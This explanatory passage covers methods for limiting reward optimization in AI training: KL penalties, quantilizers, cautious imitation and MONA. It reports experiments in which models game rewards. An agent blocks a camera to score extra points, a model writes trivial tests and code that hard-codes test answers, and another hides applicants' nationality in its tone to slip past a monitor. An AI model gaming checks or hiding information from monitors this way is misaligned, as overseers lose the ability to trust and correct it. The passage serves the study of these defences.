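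*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this can help. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a bad one that the reward model overrates 2% of the time. The answers' true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. With β at 0.05, the ideal solution gives the good answer 89% of the time and the bad one about 5%, which raises the average true value from 0.74 to 0.86. With β at 0.001, it almost always gives the bad answer.

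The KL penalty offers weaker protection than a quantilizer because it limits the average departure from the base distribution, not how much more likely each output can become. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 departs from its base distribution by 4.6 nats and can't make any output more than 100 times as likely, so it can raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to at most 0.1. A model limited to the same KL divergence could raise it to about 0.75.

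Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail even when the divergence is tiny. Suppose ordinary answers get rewards between 0 and 10, but a glitch gives one strange answer a reward of a million. If the model raises that answer's probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000, its average reward rises by about 100 even if its other answers don't improve, and the divergence is only about 0.001 nats.

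This can happen without limit only if the reward's errors are "heavy-tailed", which roughly means that enormous errors aren't rare enough to make up for their size. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, the penalty works, and weakening it can make the true value as high as you like. They tested two publicly available reward models and found mostly light tails. For one of them, even the best answer an automated search found brought little extra reward for a huge divergence. The failure they proved possible therefore doesn't seem to be a problem for those models. But errors in practice are probably related to quality, so the penalty isn't guaranteed to work either.

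### Why imitation is weakest in new situations

The quantilizer and the KL penalty both assume that the base distribution is safe. In practice, that distribution is a model's guess about what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a careful model can't rule out much in a situation nobody has faced before, and that an RL agent can exploit this.

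They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable theory of how the people it imitates behave. As in Scientist AI, each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any theory that fits everything people have done so far.
2. Change it so that people act as the theory predicts until some new event happens, and from then on do whatever gets the most reward.
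3. The event has never happened, so the changed theory fits the past equally well. The imitator can count only its extra length against it.
4. If the change takes 20 bits, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, the changed theory has about a millionth of the original's weight. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to seeking reward at a cost of at most about 14 nats.

The agent incurs this penalty only once, no matter how long it seeks reward. Imitating trustworthy people doesn't help, because the imitator has never seen them in the new situation.

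More training data helps very little. Once the simplest events have appeared in the data, they are no longer new, so the agent has to wait for a slightly more complicated new event. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that is still new grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite huge amounts of data.

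#### A silent teacher

They also tried this with a real language model, Mixtral. An RL agent based on it played a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified model played the student. The agent got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of using an ordinary penalty.

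The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student. An agent with a budget of 20 nats used much of it early to establish this pattern, then needed almost none to maintain it. It also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more silent exchanges. Agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently.

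A budget of 10 nats lets an agent make an outcome certain if its base probability is at least about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent probably stayed much closer to how Mixtral predicts a teacher would behave than to how any actual teacher behaves. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents' 89%.

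In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. The average divergence per token is lower in a long conversation because the agent spreads a one-off divergence over more tokens, so a developer who looks at that average might wrongly think the conversation is safer.

The experiment had only six successful runs (the researchers discarded a seventh because the agent had learned too little), and the failure it found, a silent teacher, is far from catastrophic. It also did not test whether seeking reward in the real world is simple enough to use little of the budget, as the theory requires. The theory describes an imitator that nobody could build, and real networks may rule out strange possibilities that an ideal reasoner would keep. Still, the experiment shows that a fairly tight budget may not keep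 a model's behaviour human.

The argument also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. In the earlier example, the 0.001 has to be the probability the model assigns to harmful plans, which in a new situation could be much higher than the probability that a person would choose one.

#### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues suggest a different base distribution. Their cautious imitator keeps a set of plausible theories about how people act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three theories put the probability of some action at 20%, 10% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true theory is in the set, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people it imitates.

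The drawback is that the system asks for help whenever its theories disagree, which happens most in new situations, where people most want an inventive AI. It should ask less often as it learns, but the researchers knew of no practical way to build such a system. They also accept that keeping a superhuman agent close to human behaviour could limit what it achieves, and describe their goal as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Bengio and Cohen have since worked on Scientist AI, which drops the reward-seeking agent.

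### Optimizing one step at a time

Another way to limit search is to limit how far ahead it looks. In ordinary RL, an action gets credit for all the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn a long plan that no human understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximize

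immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the step.

The overseer, who may be a person or another AI, judges how useful each step is likely to be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still follow long plans if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

The simplest of the team's three tests shows how ordinary RL and MONA differ. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point, and each move loses 0.01 points. If the agent pushes in one box as intended in five moves, it earns 0.95. If it first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and earn 1.85, even if this takes 15 moves. Ordinary RL credits the blocking move for the second box. Under MONA, that move loses 0.01 points and gains no approval, so the agent doesn't learn it.

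The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, with two steps each. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a reward for correct test cases, even ones that were too easy. With ordinary RL, it learned to write trivial tests and bad code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests it hadn't seen.

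In the last test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The synthetic data was built so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary RL still produced a nearly perfect score, because the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality.

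In both language-model tests, the two methods used the same rewards, so the improvement came from the shorter horizon rather than better supervision. *MONA three month later* reports that retraining with MONA also corrected an agent that had already learned to block the camera. But these tests involved only two steps or a small grid, and a research project is far more complex.

#### What the overseer may look at

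Approval stops working if it depends on results. In one version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the copy's success served as the approval. The model then learned to pass the nationality to the copy through tone, and the cheating came back. A developer therefore can't improve a poor overseer just by showing it what happened.

MONA is also adjustable, because the agent can optimize over several steps instead of one. In the grid experiment, a longer horizon made cheating more likely. But when the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its job well, so a designer with a poor overseer has to choose between an agent that fails and one that may cheat.

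The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test case and returned the expected answer. The developer also has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* that a plan could look best to humans at every step and still end badly. An agent might also have long-term goals from some other part of its training.

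MONA changes what training rewards, so it affects what a model tends to do more than what it can do. The model may still be able to block a camera or hide a message, and a developer who went back to ordinary RL could train it to do so again.

#### Giving up surprising plans

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition get less reward than one trained with ordinary RL. MONA filters out brilliant plans that nobody understands along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained this way would probably never have learned AlphaGo's move 37, which top players took for a blunder before it proved brilliant.

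The loss may be smaller than it seems, because the agent can explain a new idea before the overseer judges it, and can work much faster than people. Go and formal mathematics don't need MONA, since their scoring is exact. The loss matters more in fields such as medicine, where the best plan may look wrong for years.

In early 2025, the team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most cheating. That argument is weaker now. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and that examples have progressed from simple exploits to coordinated cyberattacks. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models also cheat more often.

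*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) examines MONA with an overseer that has to learn its job. In the original team's data from the grid, agents trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time, while those trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated but did the job properly only 11.9% of the time.

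Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. With more training, it might have learned to do the task, or learned to cheat. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the fact that it didn't cheat is weak evidence that a learned overseer can stop a capable agent from cheating.
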